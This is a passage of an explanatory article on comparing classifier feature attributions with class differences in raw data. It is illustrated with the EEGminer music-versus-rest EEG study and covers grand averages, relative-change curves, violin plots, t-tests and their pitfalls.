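# Checking a classifier's important features against the raw data with grand averages, violin plots and t-tests

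## What does it mean for a feature to be important to a model, and to differ between classes?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, or classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a diagnostic program might sort patients into those with a disease and those without it. The program receives a list of numbers about each case, and each number is a feature, such as how often a word occurs, a patient's blood pressure or the strength of a brain rhythm. Researchers have several methods for estimating which features mattered to a classifier's output. These estimates describe the program and don't establish whether the features differ between the classes. Researchers can check that by comparing the classes' original measurements directly, with averages, plots of the distribution and statistical tests.

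### A small example from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The letter in an electrode's label gives its region of the head (F for frontal, T for temporal, P for parietal, and O for occipital, at the back), and the number is odd on the left and even on the right. The signal at each electrode mixes faster and slower rhythms, which researchers divide into bands by frequency in hertz (cycles per second): delta (1 to 4), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above 30). The strength of one band at one electrode, such as alpha at O2, is one feature.

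Experiments usually record each person many times, once per trial (a single run of the task). In *EEGminer*, Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2021) recorded 761 volunteers during 30 seconds of rest and then during 30 songs, for 30 seconds each. The 31 recordings from each person resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than recordings from 31 different people would.

Suppose a classifier has to tell music from rest using three features: alpha at O2, gamma at P7 and theta at F3. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the known labels of a set of recordings, "music" or "rest", as closely as possible. These recordings are the training data. Held-out data come from subjects who were not used to train the classifier or choose the features, and they show whether it works on new people. All of a subject's recordings have to go into the same set. Otherwise,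 a program that sorts people by sex, for example, could score well by recognising individuals from the training data.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here b is a constant, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z into a probability of "music". Suppose training gives weights of 0.8 for alpha, −0.5 for gamma and 0 for theta, with b = 0. More alpha then raises the probability of "music", more gamma raises the probability of "rest", and theta has no effect.

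### What an attribution is

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to a model's output. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call an attribution local if it applies to a single input and global if it applies overall.

In the example, the weights themselves can serve as global attributions if researchers first standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance of single values from the mean). Without this step, a weight depends on the feature's unit of measurement. If a researcher switches from microvolts to nanovolts, the feature's values grow a thousandfold and its weight has to shrink by the same factor. After standardisation, the weights 0.8 and −0.5 can be compared directly. Ludwig and colleagues measure feature importance in their classifier this way.

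A neural network with many layers has no single weight per feature. One substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the score z above, the gradient is the weight, but in a non-linear model it varies from example to example. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until each input feature has a share.

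Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added to the features already present, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose one recording has standardised alpha of 1.5, gamma of −1 and theta of 0.3. Its score is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.7, compared with 0 for a recording that is average on every feature, so the Shapley values are 1.2 for alpha, 0.5 for gamma and 0 for theta. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values in larger models.

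It is hard to define what it means for a feature to be absent, since a model built for three inputs cannot run on two. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one option is to replace the missing feature with reference values regardless of the other features, and another is to use values that fit the features still present. The two options agree in general only if the features are independent of each other, which neighbouring electrodes are not. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither option is always right, and that the choice depends on whether the application needs an explanation that is true to the model or true to the data.

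Permutation importance also fills the gap regardless of the other features, by borrowing values from other recordings. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the recordings, which breaks its link with the label and with the other features alike, and measures how much worse the predictions get:

importance of xⱼ = (average error with xⱼ shuffled) − (average error with xⱼ intact)

If shuffling alpha lowers accuracy from 70% to 61%, alpha's importance to this model is nine percentage points. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) insist on computing this with held-out data, because even random noise can appear important on training data.

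These methods often rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would have a correlation of 1). At least some of those rankings must be a poor guide to the data, even if they accurately reflect something about the model.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

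A feature is important to a model if the model's output depends on it. Once the model is trained, researchers can measure this with weights, gradients or SHAP values, without using the true labels. A feature differs between classes if its distribution depends on the class. This is a property of the data, so researchers can measure it before anyone builds a classifier.

Write xⱼ for the feature and y for the label. There is no class difference if

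P(xⱼ | y = music) = P(xⱼ | y = rest)

for every value of xⱼ. This is the same as saying that xⱼ and y are statistically independent: knowing the feature, on its own, gives no help in guessing the label. A class difference is any departure from that equality, in other words any dependence between xⱼ and y.

Brain imaging researchers have long made a similar distinction. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, call a feature relevant for encoding if it varies with the experimental condition, which is a class difference in the sense above. They call it relevant for decoding if removing it would raise the error of the best possible classifier that can still use all the other features. Decoding relevance is therefore also a property of the data, but it depends on which other features are available.

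A feature's importance to a model can depend on the other features available. Ewald and colleagues give two examples. In the first, two features are independent fair coin flips, and the label records whether the coins disagree. Neither coin alone helps guess the label, since each shows heads half the time in both classes, but together they determine it. A perfect classifier therefore depends on both, although comparing the classes one feature at a time would show no difference. In the second, the label equals one feature, and another feature is a slightly noisy copy of it. The copy is strongly associated with the label but adds nothing once the original is known, so a good model may ignore it. Alpha at O1 and alpha at O2 can be related in roughly this way. Importance and class differences can also diverge in other ways, such as when a suppressor variable doesn't differ between classes but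 helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

According to *Feature salience* (2026), both users and developers of attribution methods commonly assume that a feature with a high score must be informative about the class. Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a testable requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score for xⱼ always implies that xⱼ and y are dependent. They list SHAP, LRP, permutation importance and several other popular methods as lacking it.

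In practice, researchers often compare only the means of the two classes, which can miss other differences between their distributions. Suppose the alpha values at rest are 9, 10 and 11, and those during music are 5, 10 and 15. Both means are 10, but a value of 15 indicates music, and a classifier able to use distance from 10 would benefit from the feature. A difference in means is enough to prove that two distributions differ, but they can also differ when their means are equal. Models can also ignore differences in spread. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which a feature affects only the spread of a numerical target, and a model that is optimal for squared error gives that feature no importance.

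### Null hypotheses, standard errors and p-values

All this concerns the true distributions, but a study has only a sample. Even if music had no effect on alpha, the average over one set of recordings would almost never equal the average over another. We therefore need to check whether the observed gap is larger than chance usually produces.

The standard error measures how much a mean typically varies by chance from one sample to another. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of 36 people with a mean blood sugar of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, 30/√36 = 5. Individuals therefore typically differ from the mean by about 30, while the mean would typically vary by about 5 if the study were repeated with another 36 people. Quadrupling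 the number of people would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. It condenses the data into one number, the test statistic, which grows as the data move away from what we would expect under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. If p = 0.03, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 of 100 repetitions. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

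Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, include in "every other assumption" that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. Testing a feature because a model picked it out of the same data puts that assumption in doubt. They also warn that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, that a large p-value does not show the absence of a difference, and that a tiny difference can produce a very small p-value in a big study. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods.

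### Why researchers compare explanations with the data

One reason to check important features against the raw data is to catch a misleading explanation. The best-known success of attribution included such a check. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of car and horse photographs, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. They then established that the watermark was specific to one class, which required the data as well as the map. *Feature salience* points out that later retellings merged these two observations into a story about what LRP can reveal by itself.

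Anyone can recognise a watermark in a photograph, but a map of the scalp is much harder to interpret, and EEG is full of artefacts, signals that do not come from the brain. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell whether people were closing, or imagining closing, the left or the right fist. In most runs the models did little better than guessing on new subjects, and attributions for these runs clustered around the eyes, possibly because the cue appeared on the left or right of the screen. In the two runs that passed 70% accuracy, the most relevant electrodes still lay closer to areas associated with eye movement than to those for the hand. The researchers warn that such maps are ambiguous and open to subjective bias.

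Comparing the classes can help to identify an artefact, but does not remove it. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a dataset on which an earlier study had reported 94% accuracy at telling ten handwritten characters apart. The tablet showed a row of boxes, one for each character, and participants looked at the box they were writing in. Horizontal eye movement, a single component of the signal, was enough for 85.6% accuracy. This feature differs between the classes, so it would easily pass a test of class difference. Once researchers know that the feature is eye movement, they can identify the row of boxes as the likely cause.

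The remaining reason is scientific, since a claim that alpha rises at the back of the head during music is about people, and a weight inside a classifier is only indirect evidence for it. For testing such claims, Ewald and colleagues consider a direct test of association between feature and label particularly appropriate, and some of the more elaborate importance methods needlessly complex. Ludwig and colleagues used a classifier to search for features, then checked the recordings to see whether what it had found was "actually represented in the dataset".

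## How did the EEGminer study check its features against the recordings?

Ludwig and colleagues posted the EEGminer study as a preprint in October 2021, revised it in February 2022 and published a journal version in May 2024. When the preprint appeared, researchers who wanted to classify EEG could choose frequency bands and electrodes and compute features by hand, or they could train a deep network such as EEGNet, which learns its own features but leaves them hard to interpret. EEGminer is a compromise in which the researcher fixes the kind of feature, such as the strength of a band at an electrode, and training determines the frequencies. The resulting features are called mined features.

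### How the model works

The signal from each electrode first passes through a filter, which keeps some frequencies and weakens others. Ludwig and colleagues use a generalised Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable shape. The share of a rhythm at frequency x that gets through is

F(x) = 2^(−(2|x − μ|/h)^β)

where μ is the centre of the filter, h is its bandwidth and β is its shape. The share is 1 at the centre and one half at a distance of h/2. Take a filter for alpha with a centre of 10 Hz and a bandwidth of 4 Hz. If β = 2, the curve is an ordinary bell, and a 13 Hz rhythm still gets through at 21% of its strength. If β = 10, the curve is almost a rectangle: 13 Hz is practically gone, while 11 Hz gets through almost unchanged.

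All three numbers change during training. Every filter starts with a centre of 23 Hz, a bandwidth of 44 Hz and β = 2, so its half-strength points lie at 1 and 45 Hz, the limits of the music recordings after preprocessing. Training adjusts each number according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. This works poorly with a rectangular filter, because moving its edge slightly affects only the frequencies next to that edge. A bell curve has sloping sides, so the error responds to frequencies across the whole range, and the filter can narrow and sharpen later.

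A fixed calculation then turns the filtered signals into features. One version of EEGminer averages the magnitude of each filtered signal over all frequencies, which gives one number per filter, the band magnitude. Another version computes the correlation between the filtered signals X and Y from two electrodes,

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

and drops the sign, because a delay between two signals can make a positive correlation negative. Neuroscientists call this kind of statistical link between two places functional connectivity. A third version measures how steady the timing between two rhythms is (the phase locking value). It classified about as well as the correlation version, and Ludwig and colleagues did not go on to examine its features.

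The correlation version can also link different bands, such as high frequencies at one electrode and low frequencies at another. Two rhythms with no frequency in common have a correlation of zero over a long enough window, so any such link must come from frequencies that both filters let through.

The last step is close to the logistic regression described earlier, applied to standardised features. Training minimises

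error + γ Σ|wₖ|

where the error is the mean squared difference between the model's outputs and the true labels. The second term is an L1 penalty, a charge on the absolute size of every weight. Ludwig and colleagues set γ by hand, at 0.002 for the magnitude version and 0.003 for the correlation version on the music data. A weight stays away from zero only if it reduces the error by more than it costs, so weak and redundant features tend to drop out. In the magnitude model for music and rest, this happened at FC5, FC6 and F3. (FC electrodes lie between the frontal and central regions, and AF electrodes lie towards the forehead.) That does not mean music and rest were alike at these electrodes, since a neighbour could have supplied the same information.

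The remaining weights serve as attributions, and the sign of each weight gives the feature's direction, that is, the class that higher values favour.

The model is much smaller than EEGNet, which had 1,573 adjustable numbers for the music task. The magnitude version has two filters for each of 14 electrodes. Those 28 filters have three numbers each, which together with 28 weights and one constant makes 113 adjustable numbers. The correlation version has 267, because 14 electrodes form 91 pairs and each pair needs two weights.

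### The recordings and the accuracy

The recordings come from visitors to the Science Museum in London, who were at least 12 years old and about 29 on average. They wore a commercial headset with 14 electrodes and sat still, looking at a dot on a screen, both at rest and while songs from the UK charts played in random order. The rest period always came first, so anything that drifts during a session, such as alertness or the contact between electrode and skin, could look like an effect of music. Such a drift would also appear in the raw data, so comparing the raw data could not distinguish it from a response to the songs.

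Ludwig and colleagues report 763 subjects in one version of the preprint and 761 (400 female, 361 male) in another. Imperial College London's *The MyBrainTunes Experiment*, the page where researchers can request the data, lists 761 sessions from 721 people (387 female, 334 male). The 40 extra sessions, 13 from women and 27 from men, seem to be repeat visits. If Ludwig and colleagues treated each session as a separate person, a few people could have been in both the training and the validation data. Repeat visits would make up about 5% of the sessions, so the effect on the results was probably small.

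Before training, Ludwig and colleagues restricted the signals to 1–45 Hz and removed artefacts by splitting each recording into statistically independent components and cleaning those. They then used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the subjects into ten groups, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every group had been tested on.

The EEGminer study reports accuracy as unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading if someone tested a classifier on all 31 recordings from each person. A classifier that always answered "music" would be right 97% of the time, but its UAR would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

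| Model | Music or rest | Female or male |
|---|---|---|
| EEGminer, magnitude | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| EEGminer, correlation | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| EEGminer, phase locking | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine, magnitude | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine, correlation | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| EEGNet | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The support vector machine, an older kind of linear classifier, received every feature in a set of standard bands. The scores varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05, so most of the gaps between models are too small to interpret. The scores do show that EEGminer's features, taken together, carry some information about people outside the training data. But a UAR of 0.70 can't show whether alpha at O2, or any other single feature, differs between music and rest.

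### Magnitude features and the grand averages

For the magnitude features, Ludwig and colleagues could look at every candidate at once. Each possible feature is a range of frequencies at one electrode, so 14 curves, one per electrode, cover them all. To draw these curves they used grand averages, in which each person's own average counts once towards the average for the group. They computed the grand average of the magnitude at each frequency for each class and plotted the relative change:

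relative change = (music − rest) / rest

For example, if the magnitude at some frequency were 5.0 at rest and 5.5 during music, the curve would be at +10% there. Dividing by the resting value puts changes in strong slow rhythms and weak fast ones on the same scale.

Most of the mined features that they discuss showed up clearly:

| Electrode | Mined feature during music | Grand averages |
|---|---|---|
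| O1, O2 | more alpha | more alpha |
| P7 | less gamma | less gamma |
| F7 | less at low frequencies | less delta to alpha |
| F8 | less at low frequencies | less delta to alpha |
| F8 | more high beta and gamma | more high beta and gamma |
| P7 | more theta | increase in alpha |
| AF4 | more high beta | increase in low beta |

Ludwig and colleagues call the last two cases ambiguous and do not explain them. In both, the increase appeared at the expected electrode but in a neighbouring band. The filters' sloping sides may partly explain this, since a filter centred in theta can also let through a good deal of alpha. Another possibility is that theta at P7 helped the model only in combination with other features, which a curve for a single electrode cannot show.

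Ludwig and colleagues don't say whether the recordings matched several other mined features that the model used: weaker low frequencies at AF3, AF4 and T8, weaker gamma at T7, and stronger high beta and gamma at AF3. Readers can check these electrodes in the curves, but "most" summarizes only the cases that Ludwig and colleagues chose to describe.

For female and male listeners, the EEGminer study compared only the five most important features with the recordings, and all five matched. Women had more low beta at O1 and O2, more beta at AF3, more gamma at AF4, and less theta and alpha at P8.

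These are all judgements by eye. Ludwig and colleagues report no statistical test for the magnitude features, so no threshold defines "strongly represented", their phrase for the clear matches. However, unlike a test of selected features, the curves would also reveal a large difference that the model had missed.

### Correlation features, violin plots and t-tests

There were too many correlation features to compare them all. The support vector machine used six bands at each of 14 electrodes, which makes 84 filtered signals and 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs. EEGminer's filters can have any centre and width, so the number of possible features is practically unlimited. Ludwig and colleagues therefore saved the values of the top features for each recording and compared only those.

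The researchers drew a violin plot for each feature. Each plot has a smoothed outline for each class, widest where values are most common, with dashed lines at the quartiles. Above each plot, they gave the result of an independent two-sample t-test. This test divides the difference between two means by its standard error to test the null hypothesis that the means are equal.

For music and rest, the most important features linked the left temporal and parietal areas with the right frontal area. During music, high frequencies at T7 were more strongly correlated with low frequencies at F8. Gamma at FC5 was less correlated with gamma at F7, and high frequencies at FC6 were less correlated with low frequencies at F8. The mean of every top feature differed between music and rest in the direction given by its weight. Some agreement was to be expected, though, because the plots and tests included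 the recordings used to train the model.

Ludwig and colleagues give two reasons why some of the differences were weak. They used only one randomly chosen song per person, to match the single rest recording, which limited the number of training examples. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, with a UAR of 0.68.

Sample size doesn't convincingly explain weak test results. With 761 recordings in each class, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/761) = 0.05 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.1 standard deviations is enough for p = 0.05. More songs might have helped the model find better features, but a top feature that missed this threshold differed very little between music and rest in this sample.

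The modest accuracy explains more, because a classifier can reach a UAR of 0.68 by combining many small differences. If the model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, that UAR means the average scores for music and rest are about 0.94 standard deviations apart. Twenty-five independent features could produce that gap even if each differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. EEG features are not independent, so this calculation is only approximate.

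The t-tests also treated rest and music as separate groups, although both recordings came from the same people. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a test less sensitive when a person's two recordings resemble each other, so some of the weak results might have looked stronger in a paired test.

In the comparison of women and men, all seven top features differed strongly in the t-tests, again in the direction of the model's weights. For example, women had weaker correlations between the left and right sides at FC5 and FC6, and weaker beta correlations between O1 and O2, but stronger gamma correlations between F3 and F4. The correlation model also did better on this task, with a UAR of 0.74.

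However, the two sets of p-values may not be comparable. Ludwig and colleagues say they used one song per person for the music plots, but not how many they used for the plots of female and male listeners. They trained the classifier for women and men with 300 passes through the data and the one for music and rest with 5,000, and note that both took roughly the same number of training steps. This is consistent with the dataset for women and men being about 15 times as large, with all 30 songs from each person. If the t-tests treated all these recordings as independent, even tiny differences would have produced very small p-values.

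### Features left unchecked

Some of the top features came from the best of the ten folds, so the other nine might not have produced the same list. The evidence of stability is better for the magnitude model on music and rest. Ludwig and colleagues averaged its filters over the folds and found that their average importance was close to the maximum, so training on different groups of people led to similar features.

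They also trained EEGminer on SEED, a public dataset of recordings from 15 people watching film clips meant to cause positive, neutral or negative emotions. It distinguished positive from negative emotions with a UAR of 0.75 using magnitudes and 0.74 using correlations, but the scores varied widely between folds (standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.15). The magnitude model associated positive emotion with more gamma at the temporal electrodes and less at two parietal ones, CP3 and P6.

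Ludwig and colleagues did not check any of the SEED features with grand averages, violin plots or t-tests. They point out that earlier studies had linked emotion to fast activity in the temporal areas. Those studies also used SEED, so the analyses that agree are of the same 15 people. The same finding in new participants would be more persuasive.

### The journal version and later work

In the journal version, Ludwig and colleagues count 721 subjects, which agrees with the dataset's own page. They also released their code and added a third dataset, on mental workload. In *STEW*, Lim, Sourina and Wang describe this dataset, which used a similar 14-electrode headset to record 48 people, again first at rest and then during a multitasking test. The journal abstract again presents the difference in connectivity between the left and right temporal areas during music as a new insight. In the preprint,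 this pattern came from the correlation model for music and rest, which had some weak t-tests.

Other researchers could repeat the check using Braindecode, an open-source library for brain recordings that includes the architecture by Ludwig and colleagues with all three kinds of feature. The architecture comes without trained weights, so they would have to request the recordings and train the model again. They could set aside some people's recordings before training and test the mined features only on those.

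The same team later took a different approach in *EEG-D3* (Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues, 2025). They reused the Gaussian filters in a network that learns to identify which part of a trial a short piece of EEG came from, and trained it on four datasets in which people moved their hands or imagined doing so. The network has 16 separate components, and the researchers worked out what several of them responded to by plotting their activity over the course of a trial beside the averaged raw EEG. They also ran t-tests on the components' electrode weights, but these tests show which electrodes the model consistently relies on and do not compare classes in the recordings.

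*EEG-D3* also has a control condition, which the music study lacked. In one dataset, participants sometimes saw the usual cue but kept still. A component linked to movement responded consistently when people moved their hands (0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical responses in every trial), but showed almost no consistent response in the control trials (0.03). Two standard networks, EEGNet and EEGConformer, had learned to distinguish movement from the moments before the cue. When the researchers replaced those moments with control trials, the networks' accuracy fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Apparently, much of the information the networks had used did distinguish the original classes, but was related to the cue or the timing of eye blinks.

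Eye activity may also have affected the music results. EEGminer found weaker low frequencies during music at AF3, AF4, F7 and F8, possibly because people blinked less or moved their eyes less while listening. In *EEG-D3*, the component that followed blinks was centred on 3.8 Hz and relied most on electrodes at the right front of the head, including F8. Ludwig and colleagues had cleaned the music recordings, which makes an effect from the eyes less likely but does not rule it out. In *EEG-D3*, they filtered out all visible trace of blinks, but a small network could still reconstruct most of them in people it had not been trained on. Recordings of eye movement could have tested whether the frontal difference came from the eyes, and a second period of rest after the songs would have helped to separate the effect of music from that of time.

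## What do grand averages and violin plots show, and what do they hide?

A grand average reduces each class to one number per feature, or to a curve if researchers compute it at every frequency. A violin plot shows more of the distribution but smooths it. Both can exaggerate or hide a class difference, depending on how researchers average and smooth the data. Careless averaging can also reverse the direction of the difference.

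### Averaging people or averaging recordings

If subject s has nₛ recordings in a class, with feature values xₛ₁, xₛ₂ and so on, that subject's mean is

mₛ = (1/nₛ) Σᵢ xₛᵢ

and the grand average over S subjects is

G = (1/S) Σₛ mₛ

A pooled average ignores who each recording came from:

P = Σₛ nₛmₛ / Σₛ nₛ

Subjects then count in proportion to their number of recordings. Suppose two subjects have 100 recordings each, divided very differently between classes A and B:

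| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | mean 10 (90 recordings) | mean 11 (10 recordings) |
| Subject 2 | mean 2 (10 recordings) | mean 3 (90 recordings) |
| Pooled average | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Grand average | 6 | 7 |

The pooled average for class A is (90 × 10 + 10 × 2)/100 = 9.2. Both subjects' values and the grand average are higher in class B, but the pooled average is much higher in class A. This happens because subject 1 has high values in both classes and supplied 90% of the recordings in class A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

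A classifier trained on these recordings can make the same mistake. If each subject's recordings lie close to that subject's mean, the rule "class A if the value is above 6.5" correctly classifies 180 of the 200 recordings. But the rule separates the two people rather than the two classes, so it would be useless for anyone else. The pooled averages would agree with the rule, because both link higher values to class A, but the grand averages would reveal the error.

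A reversal like this can only occur if the mix of classes varies from person to person. In the EEGminer study each person supplied one rest recording and 30 songs, so pooling and grand averaging give the same means. Recording counts are often less even in studies that discard bad recordings. One analysis in *Reduced visual evoked potential amplitude in autism spectrum disorder, a variability effect?* used between 33 and 121 trials per autistic child, so pooling would have given one child almost four times the weight of another.

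Grand averages give a mean of ten recordings the same weight as a mean of 90, although the standard error of the first is about three times as large. They can also mislead when the two classes contain different people. If subject 2 had no usable recordings in class A, the grand averages would be 10 for A and 7 for B, and the direction of the difference would reverse. Researchers should therefore average the same people in both classes where each person can supply both. This is impossible when comparing women and men, so differences between the groups in age or other characteristics carry over into the averages.

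### Why relative change looks larger at high frequencies

Ludwig and colleagues plotted the difference between music and rest as a percentage of the resting value. EEG rhythms are generally weaker at higher frequencies, so the same absolute change is a larger percentage there.

*Periodic and Aperiodic EEG Features as Potential Markers of Developmental Dyslexia* reports a mean alpha power of 2.80 with eyes closed and, in one comparison, a beta power of 0.23. Adding 0.1 to each would raise alpha by less than 4% but beta by 43%. EEGminer's curves show magnitude, which is roughly the square root of power. On that scale, alpha would be about 3.5 times as strong as beta instead of 12 times, so the gap between the percentage increases would be smaller but still considerable.

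The extra activity may not come from the brain. Tension in the face and scalp muscles adds mainly fast activity to the EEG, and a small amount can produce a large percentage increase in the gamma band, while a large absolute change in delta can be a very small percentage change. Plotting the absolute difference next to the relative change lets readers see both.

Percentage changes are also asymmetric, because a doubling appears as +100% and a halving as −50%. The log ratio, ln(music/rest), places the two equally far from zero.

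Researchers must also decide whether to average across subjects before or after calculating the percentage change. In the two-subject example, the grand average rises from 6 in class A to 7 in class B, or 17%. But subject 1 rises by 10% and subject 2 by 50%, so the average of their individual changes is 30%. Calculating the change from the grand averages gives more weight to people with strong signals, and signal strength depends partly on the skull and on the contact between electrode and skin. Averaging the individual percentages avoids this, but one person with a baseline close to zero can then dominate the result.

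### People who differ from the average

A rise of 1 in the grand average could mean that everyone rose by 1, or that half the people rose by 11 and the other half fell by 9. These two results would need very different explanations.

*A few simple steps to improve the description of group results* (Rousselet, Foxe and Bolam, 2016) compares two conditions in two groups of 11 people. The mean difference between conditions is 1.24 in group 1 (p = 0.003) and −0.03 in group 2 (p = 0.92). But six people in group 2 had a difference in the same direction as group 1, two were near zero and three went the other way. Two unusually large negative differences cancelled out much of the positive ones. From the means and p-values alone, many researchers would conclude that only group 1 responds.

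A mean near zero can also come from an even split between positive and negative values. In one experiment in *Behavioural and EEG correlates of forward and backward priming*, participants judged pictures and saw a related or unrelated word only afterwards. The researchers compared brain activity during the picture for the two kinds of word. At one electrode, the difference was positive for about half the participants and negative for the other half, and the mean was close to zero. Two groups of people with opposite responses would produce this pattern, but so would random noise in people who do not respond at all. Noise is much more plausible here, since a real effect would require the word to influence brain activity before it appeared.

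Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by checking whether each person's difference is larger than that person's own recordings would produce by chance. *Estimation of confidence limits for descriptive indexes derived from autoregressive analysis* describes such a check for heart rate. Few people followed the pattern of the sample average. On one measure, five people showed a steady increase from rest to silent arithmetic to arithmetic aloud, while two showed the opposite trend. Confidence limits for each person indicated that random estimation error could not explain these contrasts.

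### Responses that vary in timing

Many EEG studies average the signal following a repeated event, such as a flash, to obtain an event-related potential (ERP). Suppose three trials each have one brief peak of 9 microvolts, at a different moment in each trial, and are zero otherwise. Their average has three peaks of 3 microvolts, a pattern that appears in none of the trials.

If response timing varies more in one class than in the other, the peaks of their grand averages will differ in height even when the single responses are equally strong. *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Sensory Processing Predict Within-Subject Reaction Time Variability* reports that an early peak in the grand average was 36% smaller for the third of trials with the slowest reaction times than for the fastest third. The researchers then simulated trials whose peaks all had the same height but varied in timing as much as the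 real ones. The simulated grand average was 33% smaller for the slow trials, so variation in timing probably explains most of the real difference.

A response can also be missing from some trials. The study of autistic children started from a difference between groups in the averaged response to visual stimuli. When the researchers rebuilt the averages using only trials with a clear response, the overall difference was no longer significant, although the pattern across electrodes still differed between the groups. The autistic children's averaged responses may have been weak mainly because more of their trials lacked a response, rather than because each response was small.

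With features like EEGminer's band magnitude, peaks in one recording cannot cancel troughs in another, because the researchers compute a magnitude for each recording before averaging, and a magnitude cannot be negative. But the magnitude of a 30-second recording doesn't show when the activity occurred, so a short, strong burst of alpha can give the same value as weak alpha throughout.

Grand averages have a similar problem along the frequency axis, because people differ in the exact frequency of their alpha rhythm. If half of them have a sharp peak at 9 Hz and half at 11 Hz, the grand average has two peaks about half as high, or a single broad hump. You can't reliably judge the width of any one person's alpha band from such a curve.

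### Confidence bands and individual curves

Rousselet and colleagues compare a plain curve of means to a bar chart without error bars. They recommend adding a measure of uncertainty, plotting the difference between conditions directly and showing each participant's own difference. For music and rest, researchers would begin by subtracting one curve from the other for each subject:

dₛ(f) = musicₛ(f) − restₛ(f)

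At each frequency f they would then average these differences over the subjects and draw a 95% confidence band at about

mean of dₛ(f) ± 2 × SD of dₛ(f) / √S

The factor of 2 suits large samples, and small ones need a somewhat larger factor. The bootstrap is another way to compute the band. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the subjects, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean curve. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means at each frequency form the band. The computer should draw whole subjects rather than single recordings, because recordings from the same subject are not independent and drawing them separately would make the band too narrow.

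Separate bands around the music and rest curves are no substitute, because they include the differences between people. In the two-subject example, the standard error of each class average is 4, so bands around 6 and 7 would overlap almost completely, even though both subjects differ between the classes by exactly 1. In group 1 of the example from Rousselet and colleagues, the error bars also overlapped, although the confidence interval for the paired difference, 0.53 to 1.95, was well above zero.

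Rousselet and colleagues also show a curve for each participant's brain responses to two kinds of image. About 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, the group difference was not significant, but a few participants had relatively large differences. Between roughly 120 and 250 milliseconds, every participant had a difference in the same direction, which the group curve alone could not have shown. More recently, *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces* combined difference curves and bootstrap bands with dots for individual participants' average responses.

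With 761 subjects, individual curves would overlap too much to tell apart. Researchers could instead shade the range that contains the middle 80% of subjects, and add a curve showing the percentage of subjects whose magnitude rose at each frequency. With this many subjects, the shaded range would be much wider than the confidence band, just as a standard deviation is much larger than a standard error.

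A 95% band applies to each point separately. Fourteen electrodes and 45 frequencies make 630 points, so the band would exclude zero at about 32 of them on average even if the classes did not differ. Neighbouring frequencies tend to vary together, so these false positives would often form continuous stretches that look like a real effect. Picking such a stretch and then testing it on the same recordings would be circular.

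A comparison of women and men has no within-person difference to calculate, but researchers can still draw a band around the difference between the two group averages by resampling the women and the men separately.

### How to build a violin plot

A violin plot starts from a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every value and adds up the curves. The formula, also given in MedCalc's *Violin plots*, the documentation of a statistics program, is

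f̂(x) = (1/(nh)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

with K(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). Here n is the number of values and h is the bandwidth, the standard deviation of each bell.

With a bandwidth of 1, the bell curves centred on the values 1, 2 and 4 contribute 0.242, 0.399 and 0.054 at x = 2, so the density there is 0.695/3 = 0.23. The data have no value at x = 3, but the density there is still 0.18 because the neighbouring curves extend to x = 3.

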